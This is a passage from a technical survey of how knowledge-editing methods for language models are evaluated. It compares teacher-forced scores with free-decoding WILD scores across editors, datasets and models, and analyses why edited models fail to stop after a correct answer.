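The two scores differ most visibly under sampling. Greedy decoding always picks a token with a probability of 0.85, but random sampling at the model's own probabilities picks it only 85% of the time. Jeong and colleagues used 0.85 as KLOD's threshold in their main experiments. If each token of a four-token target had exactly that probability, the edit would score 100% under teacher forcing, but sampling would produce the full target in only about 52% of attempts. Beam search, which keeps several candidate answers and returns the one with the highest overall probability, can also return a different answer from greedy decoding.

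The same text can be tokenized in more than one way. A model might write "Coppola" as "Cop" and "pola" where the gold target has "Copp" and "ola". Any token-by-token comparison then marks the correct name wrong, but comparing the finished text marks it right. Free decoding can score higher than the all-tokens test for this reason alone.

Leading spaces cause a similar problem. Many tokenizers treat "Seattle" with a space before it and "Seattle" without one as different tokens. If the scoring code joins the prompt and target without the space, it scores a token that the model would rarely generate in running text. A grader that strips spaces from the free answer will accept "Seattle" either way. Joining the two strings before tokenizing can also merge characters across the boundary into one token, so the model receives different prompt tokens in the two tests.

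Rounding errors can make the two scores differ when two tokens are almost equally likely. Generation usually reuses stored results from earlier steps, so it does the arithmetic in a different order from a single teacher-forced pass and produces different rounding errors. Editing researchers often run models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only about two to three significant decimal digits, so a small difference can change which token ranks first.

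Low precision also produces exact ties between token scores. The software then chooses by a fixed rule, such as taking the token with the lower index. The equivalence still holds if both tests use the same rule, but may fail otherwise.

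## Success rates when edited models answer freely

Yang and colleagues scored the same edited models with the older teacher-forced method and on answers the models wrote themselves, to see how much the choice of test matters. Each model had only one edit, so interference between edits cannot explain the differences between the scores.

### QAEdit

Of QAEdit's 19,249 questions, 3,610 come from Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google Search. Another 11,313 come from TriviaQA, which was collected from trivia websites, and 4,326 come from SimpleQA, a difficult set of short factual questions curated by OpenAI. Almost half of the questions are about art and culture or history and politics.

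The source datasets contain only questions and answers, so Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 to identify the subject of each question and write the rewordings for the generalization test. They checked some of the rewordings by hand. For the locality test, they paired each record with a random unrelated question from zsRE.

Each model was tested only on the QAEdit questions it had answered wrongly before editing: 12,715 for Llama-2-7b-chat, 10,213 for Mistral-7b and 10,467 for Llama-3-8b. The edits therefore correct real mistakes, whereas CounterFact's edits install false statements. An unedited model should score about zero when it answers the edit questions freely, so nearly all of an edited model's score comes from the edit. However, this selection removes the easier questions, and comparisons between models are less exact because the question sets differ somewhat between models.

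The 10,000 records from each of the two older datasets had no such filter.

### The WILD protocol

The two evaluations differ in four settings:

| Setting | Older protocol | WILD |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The question alone | An instruction followed by the question |
| Earlier answer tokens | Taken from the gold target | Generated by the model (greedy decoding) |
| End of the answer | The length of the gold target | A full stop, a line break or an end-of-text token |
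| Score | Match ratio | Correct or incorrect, according to GPT-4o-mini |

The prompt gives the instruction "Please answer the question", then the question between the labels "Q:" and "A:". This added text represents the many kinds of text that might surround a question in practice, since users rarely repeat the exact prompt an editor trained on.

Ending the answer at a full stop is simple, but it could cut off an answer that contains an abbreviation, such as "St. Louis". The protocol also needs a maximum length for answers that never reach a stop token. Gu and colleagues object that WILD-style templates often allow 512 tokens, far more than such short targets need. *CrispEdit* (2026), which introduces an editor for large numbers of facts, follows WILD and sets a limit of 40 tokens. The limit probably has little effect on the score, because an answer that reaches that length without a full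 stop or line break is usually repeating itself, and the judge is instructed to mark repeated answers as incorrect.

Other researchers have started to use free decoding as a main measure. Jung and colleagues treat it as a core metric, and *CrispEdit* reports WILD results with and without the instruction and uses teacher forcing for only one comparison.

### What the 38.5% averages

The 38.5% figure is the average for six editors on one model, Llama-2-7b-chat, and one dataset, QAEdit. FT-M scored 61.1%, ROME 58.5%, MEMIT 55.2%, MEND 33.3%, WISE 21.6% and GRACE 1.2%. WISE and GRACE add memory to the model. The other four editors change its original weights, and on average they corrected 52.0% of its mistakes.

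Yang and colleagues attribute the contrasting 96.8% to earlier work, but the same six editing methods also averaged exactly 96.8% in their own experiment when they used the older protocol on the same model and questions. This comparison is stronger than one with earlier papers because only the test changed.

Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison on Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b and on the two older datasets. They used a corrected version of ROME throughout and left out MEND on Llama-3-8b because it does not support that architecture. These are the reliability scores of the other five editors on Llama-3-8b, with the older protocol's score first and WILD's second:

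| Editor | zsRE | CounterFact | QAEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.6% → 82.0% | 99.9% → 87.7% | 98.7% → 69.1% |
| MEMIT | 98.2% → 80.3% | 99.8% → 88.2% | 96.7% → 64.9% |
| FT-M | 100.0% → 70.6% | 100.0% → 91.6% | 100.0% → 56.0% |
| GRACE | 99.9% → 3.6% | 100.0% → 0.8% | 99.9% → 1.8% |
| WISE | 85.9% → 9.1% | 80.7% → 21.2% | 91.0% → 12.1% |

The choice of test also affects which editor looks best. FT-M scored 100% on all nine combinations of model and dataset under the older protocol, but came first on only three under WILD. On QAEdit with Llama-3-8b, it scored 13 points lower than ROME under WILD. This difference was not visible under the older protocol because both editors scored close to the maximum.

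Success rates and rankings under WILD also depend on the model, so an editor's result on one model is a poor guide to how it will do on another. MEND scored 28.8% on zsRE with Llama-2-7b-chat but 71.9% with Mistral-7b, where it was the best of the six editors.

### GRACE and WISE

Yang and colleagues write that GRACE and WISE fall below 5% on both reliability and generalization. Their results support this for GRACE's reliability, which never exceeds 3.6%. WISE falls below 5% only with Mistral-7b on zsRE and QAEdit, and it reaches 52.1% with Llama-2-7b-chat on CounterFact. Yang and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to false text that the models add after the correct answer.

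On QAEdit, GRACE does better on reworded questions than on the questions used for the edits. With Llama-3-8b, its reliability is 1.8% and its generalization is 10.3%, and the same pattern holds for the other two models. This is probably because many rewordings are too far from the original question to activate GRACE's stored edit, so the model answers as it would have without the edit. Some of those answers will be right, even though the model got the original wording wrong.

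If so, an unedited model would get most of GRACE's 10.3%, and a few points of the other editors' generalization scores on QAEdit may not come from editing either. Testing the unedited models on the reworded questions would show whether this is true.

### Results on the older datasets

QAEdit might simply be harder than the datasets that earlier papers used. To separate the effect of the data from that of the protocol, one can compare average reliability on all three datasets. The averages for all editors cover 17 combinations of editor and model, and those without GRACE and WISE cover 11:

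| Dataset | All editors, older protocol | All editors, WILD | Without GRACE and WISE, older protocol | Without GRACE and WISE, WILD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 95.6% | 43.8% | 95.1% | 64.4% |
| CounterFact | 96.5% | 55.7% | 97.6% | 77.9% |
| QAEdit | 95.6% | 38.9% | 94.3% | 56.4% |

Reliability falls by 52 points on zsRE and 41 on CounterFact, so the new questions cannot be the main cause of the drop. Under the older protocol, the averages for all editors on the three datasets are within a point of one another.

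The dataset matters once the models answer freely. Excluding GRACE and WISE, the WILD averages for CounterFact and QAEdit are about 21 points apart, as much as the remaining editors lose on CounterFact from the change of protocol. CounterFact's targets are mostly single tokens, which leaves less room for error within the answer. zsRE includes facts that a model may already know, and Yang and colleagues do not report how unedited models score on it under WILD. Part of ROME's 82.0% on zsRE could therefore come from answers that were right before the edit.

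Generalization also falls, but the gap between reliability and generalization nearly closes on two of the datasets. Under the older protocol, rewording the question lowers the score by 16 points on zsRE and 18 on QAEdit, compared with about four on each under WILD. WILD adds an instruction even to the original question, so its reliability test already uses a prompt that was not used in editing. Edits that depend on the exact wording tend to fail that test too, so the smaller gap does not mean that edits carry over better to new wordings.

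### Scores that rise under WILD

In five of the 17 combinations, generalization on CounterFact is higher under WILD than under the older protocol:

| Model | Editor | Older protocol | WILD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8b | ROME | 42.2% | 49.1% |
| Llama-3-8b | MEMIT | 51.6% | 55.7% |
| Llama-3-8b | FT-M | 58.8% | 61.3% |
| Mistral-7b | ROME | 46.6% | 48.8% |
| Mistral-7b | MEMIT | 53.9% | 58.3% |

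No generalization score rises on zsRE or QAEdit. Yang and colleagues don't explain the exceptions, but the length of the targets may be the reason. With a single-token target, the older test is strict because it checks only whether the model's first token is correct. If an edit changes the Space Needle's location to Rome and the model continues a reworded prompt with "the city of Rome", the edit fails the older test because the first token is "the", but a judge reading the whole answer would accept it.

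The instruction may also help. CounterFact's prompts are unfinished sentences that a model can continue in many ways, and asking the model for an answer makes a direct one more likely. Yang and colleagues note that such instructions usually improve the unedited Llama-3-8b's results.

For this effect to account for the 49.1% of ROME's edits to Llama-3-8b that pass WILD on reworded prompts, WILD would have to accept roughly one in five of the edits that the older test failed. On the original CounterFact prompts, nearly all of ROME's edits pass the older test, and 87.7% pass WILD. If the edits that pass the older test on reworded prompts also pass WILD at that rate, they make up 37% of all edits, and the remaining 12 points must come from edits that the older test failed. The same calculation gives one in five for MEMIT and slightly less for FT-M.

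On the original prompts, almost no edits fail the older test, so hardly any could newly pass under WILD, and the score can only fall. WILD is therefore more lenient than the older protocol in one respect and stricter in others, and its effect on a score depends on how many edits each difference affects. Yang and colleagues separated the effects of the individual settings in further experiments, but only for reliability on QAEdit.

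### Locality after a single edit

According to *Evaluate*, ZJUNLP's documentation for EasyEdit, the toolkit's older locality score compares the edited model's predictions with the unedited model's. Jeong and colleagues make the same comparison.

Yang and colleagues do not give a formula for locality under WILD, but WILD probably also compares the edited model with the unedited one, here using the answers they generate freely. GRACE scores exactly 100% on all three datasets with all three models. This would be almost impossible if locality were measured against the dataset's own answers, because no unedited model gets all of those right.

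For single edits to Llama-3-8b, the locality scores were as follows, again with the older protocol first:

| Editor | zsRE | CounterFact | QAEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.4% → 92.3% | 93.1% → 84.5% | 98.2% → 92.0% |
| MEMIT | 98.8% → 88.9% | 91.8% → 82.8% | 96.7% → 88.1% |
| FT-M | 95.3% → 59.7% | 24.3% → 13.8% | 91.7% → 61.0% |
| GRACE | 100.0% → 100.0% | 100.0% → 100.0% | 100.0% → 100.0% |
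| WISE | 99.3% → 87.3% | 84.7% → 93.1% | 99.4% → 88.1% |

Yang and colleagues conclude from such scores that a single edit generally has little effect on a model. That conclusion is reasonable for ROME and MEMIT but not for FT-M on Llama-3-8b, where one edit changed about four in ten answers to random unrelated questions. On CounterFact, whose locality questions concern close neighbours of the edited subject, one edit changed most of the answers. Fine-tuning a model until it memorises one fact seems to affect far more than that fact, and the older score on zsRE, 95.3%, shows little of this damage.

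GRACE's perfect scores mean little on their own, because an editor that did nothing would get the same scores. When models edited with GRACE answer freely, they rarely give correct answers to the questions the edits targeted.

WISE's locality on CounterFact rises under WILD with all three models (from 83.0% to 95.8% on Llama-2-7b-chat, for instance). MEND's also rises on both models that support it. A more lenient comparison of answers seems unlikely to be the cause, because it should also have helped ROME and MEMIT, whose scores fell. For WISE, the cause may be the router that decides whether to use the edited memory. Without the instruction, a question about a close neighbour looks much like the edited prompt, so the router may use the edited memory by mistake. The instruction makes the two less alike. Nobody has tested this, and it would not explain MEND's rise, because MEND has no router.

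### What is wrong with the usual locality scores

Many papers score locality against the dataset's answers instead of the unedited model's. Liu and colleagues argue that this is the wrong comparison, because locality is supposed to measure change. The dataset's answer may differ from the one the model would have given before the edit, either in substance or only in wording. When the tester supplies the answer's tokens, the score also depends on how predictable the answer itself is. Each prediction is scored only as right or wrong, so the score can miss a large shift in the probabilities.

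Their check on the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct found similar results on CounterFact and zsRE. On CounterFact, about half of the model's free replies disagreed with the dataset's answer. On the questions where they disagreed, the model still gave the true answer a higher probability than the edit's false one 81.2% of the time, so it passed the usual CounterFact test on facts it apparently did not know.

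EasyEdit's before-and-after score avoids the first problem because it compares the edited model's predictions with the same model's predictions before the edit. But it still supplies the answer's tokens, so the later predictions can stay the same even if the edit has changed which answer the model would give. This may be one reason FT-M's older locality score is so much higher on zsRE than on CounterFact, where the answers are short.

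Liu and colleagues propose comparing the two models at the point where the answer begins. Let $S_k(q,\theta)$ be the $k$ most probable next tokens after question $q$ for the original weights $\theta$, and $S_k(q,\theta^*)$ the same for the edited weights. The score is the share of tokens that the two lists have in common:

$$O_k(q) = \frac{|S_k(q,\theta) \cap S_k(q,\theta^*)|}{k}$$

For $k=1$, this is 1 if the model's most probable token is unchanged and 0 otherwise. They also report the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which takes every token's probability into account.

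To compare the measures, they used MEMIT to write 2,000 facts into Llama-3-8B-Instruct in one batch and varied the weight $\lambda$ that MEMIT puts on preserving other knowledge. A lower $\lambda$ should mean more damage:

| $\lambda$ | zsRE, match ratio | zsRE, same first choice | CounterFact, true answer preferred | CounterFact, same first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 38.5% | 100% | 89.3% | 100% |
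| 1,500,000 | 39.4% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 95.4% |
| 150,000 | 42.2% | 56.0% | 89.2% | 86.5% |
| 15,000 (usual) | 43.4% | 43.6% | 87.7% | 76.8% |
| 1,500 | 43.1% | 38.4% | 87.2% | 74.3% |
| 150 | 42.9% | 29.4% | 87.1% | 74.1% |

At the lowest setting, the model's first choice had changed on 70% of zsRE's unrelated questions, yet the match ratio was four points higher than before editing, and the ordinary CounterFact score had fallen by only two points. These scores are more sensitive on some models than others. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the CounterFact score dropped from 85.8% to 68.5%, in the expected order.

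The ranking of editing methods also depends on the measure. After 2,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AlphaEdit had a higher match ratio than MEMIT on unrelated questions (45.3% against 43.3%), but it kept the model's first choice on fewer of them (32.6% against 46.0%). RLEdit's match ratio was 36.7%, two points below the unedited model's, but it changed the first choice on more than 98% of the questions.

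Liu and colleagues then checked whether each measure ranks ten editors similarly on both datasets. They used Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.97 for the first-choice measure, 0.28 for the rule that every answer token must be right, and −0.09 for the more common scores. The last figure is weaker evidence against the common scores than it seems, because it compares two different tests, CounterFact's choice between two answers and zsRE's match ratio.

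The new measure covers only the first token of the answer and ignores other valid continuations, a weakness that Liu and colleagues partly acknowledge. If the unedited model begins with "The" and the edited one goes straight to the name, their first tokens differ even if both give the same fact. This probably happened often on zsRE if the edits made the model answer more briefly, which would also explain why the match ratio went up. The 70% is therefore better read as a measure of changed behaviour than of lost knowledge. Comparing complete free answers before and after the edit could separate the two, although it would require generation and a judge.

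### Limits of the re-evaluation

Yang and colleagues describe their study as an "existence proof" that evaluation practice has fundamental problems. They do not claim to have covered every editor or model. All three models they tested have seven or eight billion parameters. Because the samples are large, random error in the reliability scores is about one percentage point at most, and the main uncertainty is whether the results carry over to other models and prompts. WILD used one instruction and one judge, and changing either could change the scores.

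The study covers only editors that change a model's weights or add memory to it. Yang and colleagues left out methods that put the new fact in the prompt and concede that these may do better on question answering. All the scores above are for single edits, and most of these editors do far worse when edits are made in sequence.

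## Which parts of the test cause the drop

WILD changes the prompt, the source of the earlier answer tokens, the grader and the stopping rule all at once, so its total scores cannot show which change matters most. Yang and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment that changed one setting at a time. They used 3,000 QAEdit questions, Llama-3-8b and five editors, with one edit per model. They write that the findings also hold for other models and datasets, but publish the results of each step only for this combination.

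### From the older protocol to WILD

Each row in the table below keeps the changes from the rows above it. In every row except the last, the tester cuts the answer to the length of the gold target.

| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older protocol | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
| Instruction added | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% |
| Free decoding | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% |
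| Model judge | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% | 48.2% |
| Natural stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

ROME loses 42.9 points in total: 5.5 from the instruction, 7.9 from free decoding, 6.8 from the judge and 22.7 from the natural stop. The natural stop also causes the largest loss for FT-M, MEMIT and WISE. It accounts for 40% to 53% of the total loss for these three editors and ROME. GRACE's score is already close to zero before the stopping rule changes.

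The last row has the same settings as the WILD test on all 10,467 questions, but the scores do not match. ROME scored 69.1% on the full set and 55.6% here, and MEMIT scored 64.9% and 52.9%. Random error on 3,000 questions is only about two points, and the scores under the older protocol agree to within 0.2 points, so something in the later steps must have differed, perhaps the judge's prompt or a length limit. Yang and colleagues do not comment on the mismatch. Because of it, the size of each step is less certain than one would expect from scores reported to a tenth of a point.

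They also ran the steps without the instruction:

| Test, question alone | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older protocol | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
| Free decoding | 100.0% | 96.7% | 92.9% | 99.6% | 76.5% |
| Model judge | 100.0% | 95.4% | 88.6% | 99.2% | 70.0% |
| Natural stop | 20.2% | 47.8% | 46.1% | 30.1% | 4.6% |

Free decoding lowers scores very little here, except for WISE. FT-M's score doesn't drop at all, which follows from the equivalence proof because FT-M gets every teacher-forced token right. Nearly all of the drop comes from the natural stop, which lowers scores by 42 to 80 points.

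### What the instruction does

Adding the instruction to the last row of the second table gives the last row of the first. The two tables therefore show what the instruction does at four different stages, in percentage points:

| Test to which the instruction is added | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, match ratio, gold length | −6.3 | −5.5 | −5.8 | −58.6 | −7.0 |
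| Free decoding, match ratio, gold length | −20.0 | −11.6 | −14.3 | −96.0 | −17.3 |
| Free decoding, judge, gold length | −24.9 | −17.1 | −18.2 | −98.9 | −21.8 |
| Free decoding, judge, natural stop | +32.6 | +7.8 | +6.8 | −30.1 | +6.2 |

The amount by which the instruction lowers scores varies, because it has two opposing effects. It makes edited models less likely to begin with the right answer, because the prompt no longer matches the one used for the edit. Teacher forcing hides most of this damage by supplying the correct tokens after a bad start. But the instruction also helps the models stop. A language model can follow a bare question with almost any kind of text, but after "A:" the obvious continuation is a short reply and a line break.

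For every editor except GRACE, the instruction does more good by helping the model stop than harm by making it less likely to begin with the right answer. ROME begins with the right answer in 78.3% of cases with the instruction and 95.4% without it, yet the judge accepts more of its complete answers with the instruction.

The instruction also changes how the editors compare. FT-M's final score is less than half of ROME's without the instruction, but the two are within three points when it is included. A single prompt can therefore give a misleading ranking, which is a good reason to report results with and without the instruction, as *CrispEdit* does.

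### Whether teacher forcing is the most severe flaw

Yang and colleagues call teacher forcing the most severe problem with the older evaluations because it leaks both the content and the length of the answer. Elsewhere in the paper, they list cutting the output at the length of the gold answer as a separate flaw. Their results support ranking teacher forcing as the most severe problem only if the leaked length counts as part of it.

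The leaked content matters less than the leaked stopping point. With the instruction, replacing the gold tokens with the model's own lowers the scores of FT-M, ROME and MEMIT by 8 to 14 points, and letting the model stop naturally lowers them by 17 to 23. Without the instruction, the difference is far larger. If both leaks are counted as part of teacher forcing, it explains 68% to 78% of the total loss for every editor except GRACE, which loses more from the instruction than from both leaks together.

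Even the size of the drop from leaked content depends on the grader. If the grader requires every token to be right, free decoding at the gold length gives the same score as teacher forcing. The 7.9 points that ROME loses at this step are therefore partial credit for tokens that came after a mistake. The judge then removes most of the remaining partial credit. If Yang and colleagues had introduced a strict grader before free decoding, the whole fall from 93.0% to about 78% would have appeared to come from the grader.

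The error propagation that Yang et al. and Jung et al. describe cannot explain the loss at the natural stop. A model that has just written "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" has made no mistake yet, so what it writes next cannot be the result of an earlier wrong token.

Most targets in the CounterFact dataset are a single token, so teacher forcing can leak almost none of the answer and gives almost no partial credit. On Llama-3-8b, WISE still loses about 60 points on CounterFact when the test changes to WILD, and ROME loses about 12. These losses must therefore come mainly from the prompt and from text after the answer.

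A paper can therefore switch to free decoding and still avoid the part of the test that lowers scores the most. *HoReN* (2026), which introduces a retrieval-based editor for long sequences of edits, uses greedy free decoding but generates exactly as many tokens as the target has, and scores the share that match. Without the instruction, the five editors above score between 76.5% and 100% under this rule, and between 4.6% and 47.8% with the natural stop and the judge.

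### What the models write after the right answer

Yang and colleagues compared answers cut at the gold length with the same answers at the natural stop. They found three kinds of extra text, with an example of each:

| Extra text | Question | Gold target | Answer at the natural stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics? | Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen | The full name three times in a row |
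| Irrelevant | Who was the first lady nominated member of the Rajya Sabha? | Mary Kom | Mary Kom is the first woman boxer to qualify for the Olympics |
| Incorrect | When does April Fools' Day end at noon? | April 1st | April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd |

In the examples about Mary Kom and April Fools' Day, the model uses the answer as the subject of a new sentence. The edit made the name or date likely after the question, but a name or date is also a normal way to begin a statement. The model writes no full stop or line break after the answer, so WILD's stopping rule lets it continue.

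The same rule hides other errors, and in this respect WILD is more lenient than real use. If the model had written "April 1st." and then a false second sentence, the test would have ended at the full stop and the judge would have accepted the answer, but a user would have seen both sentences.

Some kinds of extra text are more harmful than others. Someone who reads Röntgen's name three times still learns the right fact. Under the judge's instructions, however, repeated answers are incorrect, as are answers that contradict the gold target. The instructions don't cover irrelevant additions, such as the sentence about Mary Kom, so the judge could accept or reject them. Yang and colleagues do not report how common each kind is, so the 22.7 points that ROME loses at the natural stop could come mostly from repeated correct answers or mostly from false statements.

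Dividing the score at the natural stop by the judge's score at the gold length gives a rough estimate of how many good beginnings survive:

| Prompt | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 20% | 50% | 52% | 30% | 7% |
| With the instruction | 70% | 71% | 75% | – | 22% |

These figures are upper limits because some answers fail at the gold length only because they are cut off too early. For example, an answer that begins with "The winner was" may fail there but pass once the model can finish. Such answers raise the score at the natural stop, but they are not survivors. GRACE has no figure with the instruction because almost none of its answers begin correctly.

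### Why editing does not teach a model to stop

Editors could add a stop token to the gold target to train a model to end its answer, but the published objectives do not mention one. FT-M's loss covers only the target answer. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) trains GRACE's stored vectors with the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the desired output. The loss in *WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) is $-\log P(y \mid x)$ plus a term that trains the router.

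Jeong and colleagues define the training positions for KLOD most precisely. They join the prompt and target into one sequence and divide the predictions into those for target tokens, which the edit should make more likely, and those for prompt tokens, which it should leave unchanged. The prediction after the last target token is in neither group, because the sequence has no next token to compare it with. KLOD's loss therefore neither trains the model to stop there nor directly preserves its original tendency to do so.

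It is very unlikely that the training target included a stop token. The formula alone is not enough to rule this out, because the code could add one when it prepares the target. But FT-M learned every target token perfectly, and without the instruction the test prompt is the same as the edit prompt. If the target had included a stop token, FT-M would have learned that too, and nearly all its answers would have ended in the right place. Only 20.2% passed at the natural stop. GRACE's fall from 99.2% to 30.1% on the same prompts is further evidence that the target had no stop token.

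Even without a stop token, KLOD did almost as well on CounterFact in free decoding as under teacher forcing. Jeong and colleagues edited an instruction-tuned model, which has learned to end its replies, and KLOD's probability threshold limits how far each edit goes. This suggests that a model can keep its tendency to stop if the edit changes little else. FT-M may weaken that tendency more than KLOD does, because it trains until the model has memorised the answer.

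Adding a stop token would be a simple experiment and might recover many of the lost answers. It could also make the edited model end its replies too early on other questions, so the experiment would need a locality test with longer answers. Yang and colleagues name reliable stopping as a goal for future editing methods.

### Why GRACE fails once the prompt changes

Each entry in GRACE's codebook consists of a key, a value and a radius. The key $k_i$ is the model's internal vector for the edit prompt just before a chosen layer. The value $v_i$ is a vector trained to make the model produce the target. When a new prompt arrives, GRACE finds the nearest key and applies the rule

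$$h_{\text{out}} = \begin{cases} v_i & \text{if } d(h_{\text{in}}, k_i) < \varepsilon_i \\ f(h_{\text{in}}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $h_{\text{in}}$ is the vector entering the layer, $f$ the layer's original computation, $d$ the distance and $\varepsilon_i$ the radius. Outside the radius, the model behaves exactly as it did before the edit.

In GPT-style models, Hartvigsen and colleagues replace only the vector of the prompt's final token. Wang and colleagues use the same setting in their comparison, and so does *MEMOIR* (2025), a paper on another editor for long sequences of edits. A bare question ends with a question mark, but WILD's prompt ends with "A:". The vector for that colon is probably too far from the stored key, so GRACE does not apply the edit.

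The scores fit this explanation closely. On QAEdit, a model that ignores its edit should score about zero under WILD, and GRACE scores 0.0%. If the GRACE-edited model is ignoring its edit, its 41.2% under teacher forcing with the instruction is roughly what the unedited model would get from partial credit. Wang and colleagues found something similar on zsRE with Llama-2-7B, where GRACE scored 0.36 on reworded questions after a single edit, the same as the unedited model's score on the dataset.

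Yang and colleagues' step-by-step results contradict their explanation that GRACE collapses on Llama-3-8b because the model adds false text after correct answers. With the instruction, the judge accepts only 0.3% of GRACE's answers at the gold length, so there are hardly any correct answers for later text to spoil. The explanation does fit GRACE without the instruction, where the edit takes effect and the model then keeps generating text after the answer.

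GRACE still rarely recognised reworded questions when Wang and colleagues tried initial radii from 1 to 500. They found that the radii shrink when edits conflict, but this cannot explain failures after a single edit. Their broader explanation is that the final token's vector in a GPT-style model is a poor guide to the meaning of the whole question. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) also attributes GRACE's weak generalisation to its memory-based design. In that paper's test of 2,000 successive edits, GRACE had the best locality of the existing methods compared.

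GRACE's original tests would not have exposed the problem, because none of them required a GPT-style model to answer a question freely. Hartvigsen and colleagues tested question answering on T5, a small model with a separate encoder for the input, where GRACE's edits did work on unseen rewordings. For GPT-2 XL they measured perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts each word of a text given the correct earlier words.

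### Why WISE falls so far

WISE's side memory is an edited copy, $W'$, of one of the model's feed-forward weight matrices, $W$. For each question, the router measures how strongly the edit affects that layer and uses the edited copy if

$$\lVert a(x)\,(W' - W) \rVert_2 > \varepsilon$$

where $a(x)$ is the input to the matrix for question $x$ and $\varepsilon$ is the smallest value recorded for any edit. An unfamiliar prompt could fall below this threshold and send the question to the original weights.

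The router probably causes only a small part of the loss. If it sent every question to the original weights, WISE would score close to GRACE's 41.2% with teacher forcing and the instruction, but it scores 83.8%. Even if misrouting caused the entire seven-point loss from the instruction, it would have affected only about one question in seven. WISE may cope better with added text because Wang and colleagues train it with random words before the question. Training without these words lowered its reliability after 1,000 edits by 0.15.

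A larger problem is that WISE often learns the answer incompletely. Free decoding costs it 14.3 points even on the original prompt, far more than any other editor. Wang and colleagues list failed edits to Llama-2-7B and find that many are wrong in only some of their tokens:

| Gold target | Output after the edit |
|---|---|
| Aki Kaurismäki | Wime Kaurismäki |
| Persian | Dutchian |
| American English | English English |
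| Golestan Province | Lestan Province |

These outputs look like products of teacher forcing, because a model would be unlikely to write "Dutchian" on its own. If the tokenizer splits "Persian" into "Pers" and "ian", the model could first predict "Dutch", then be given the correct first token, "Pers", and predict "ian". Joining the two predictions gives "Dutchian". This answer would get half credit under the match ratio, although in free decoding the model would probably have named the wrong language.

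WISE also has the most trouble stopping. At most 7% of its good beginnings survive without the instruction, and 22% with it. Once the router chooses the edited copy, the model uses it to generate the whole reply, so weights trained to produce the answer also affect every token after it. This could encourage repetition. FT-M's weight changes are similarly unrestricted, and it has the lowest survival rate of the other editors on the bare question. ROME and MEMIT, which tie their changes to the subject's key, do better. This pattern suggests that unrestricted changes make stopping harder, but nobody has tested whether that explains the difference.

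### Whether running on is a failure of the edit

One can object that continuing past the answer has nothing to do with the edited fact. A model that writes "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" three times has learned who won the prize but fails to stop, which can also happen in unedited models, especially those not trained to answer questions. On this view, the score at the gold length measures the edit, since the further loss at the natural stop comes from the failure to stop.

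Studies of reasoning tasks show that a model's ability to finish an answer can differ from its ability to get the answer right. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that began by examining its own performance. It had reached the token limit in 80.5% of its answers, but 96% of the answers it finished were correct. The finished answers may have been to easier problems, so the 96% does not show that the model could have solved the rest. The two abilities are also hard to separate inside the model. When the model edited its late layers to reduce excessive generation, one wrong answer became right and six right answers became wrong on one test.

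For edited facts, there are two replies to the objection. First, a user receives the complete answer, and "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd" is false even if the model has learned the date. Second, the survival rates suggest that editing itself affects when the model stops. FT-M, GRACE and ROME all begin correctly on at least 95% of the bare questions, so their correct beginnings come from nearly the same questions and the same underlying model. Yet at most 20% of FT-M's correct beginnings survive, compared with about 50% of ROME's. If running on were only a habit of the original model, these rates should be about equal.

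With the instruction, GRACE appears to leave the model's behavior unchanged, so its results are indirect evidence about the unedited model. Only 0.3% of GRACE's answers are right at the gold length, or about 31 of the 10,467 questions that the unedited model fails. The unedited model therefore rarely begins with the right answer and then spoils it. It answers the other 8,782 QAEdit questions acceptably. Even if only a tenth of those replies begin directly with the gold answer, the model spoils fewer than 4% of the answers it begins correctly. With the same prompt, FT-M, ROME and MEMIT spoil at least 25% to 30% of theirs.

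This estimate suggests that editing causes most of the running on when the prompt includes the instruction. It assumes that GRACE's edit never takes effect on these prompts. It also compares facts the model already knew with facts it has just been given, and a model may finish an answer more easily when the fact is familiar. No comparable estimate is available for the bare question, where the losses are largest, so the objection may be right there.

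A direct comparison would start with questions that the unedited model answers correctly when its output is cut to the length of the gold answer. The tester would let the model generate until it stops on its own, with and without the instruction, and count how many answers the extra text makes wrong. The tester would then edit the same answers into the same model and repeat the count. Any increase would have to come from the edit, because the question, the answer and the judge stay the same. The comparison could understate the damage, since answers the model already knows might need only small weight changes. The tester could therefore also state new facts in the unedited model's prompt and check whether it stops after repeating them.

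*Steering Out of the Loop* (2026) shows how to account for differences in decoding. It studies a small reasoning model that often runs until it reaches its length limit, even before any change to its weights. It applies eight decoding fixes, including one that intervenes when a block of words occurs three times in a row. A modified model gets credit for added ability only if it solves more of the problems the unedited model failed than the unedited model solves with further attempts. In an editing test, applying the same loop detector to edited and unedited models would remove most repetition from both and leave the irrelevant and false additions. ROME's loss on the bare question would be an effect of the prompt and the stopping rule if the unedited model spoiled half of the answers it began well there, but a side effect of editing if it spoiled only a few.

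## Grading a free answer: exact match, string search and model judges

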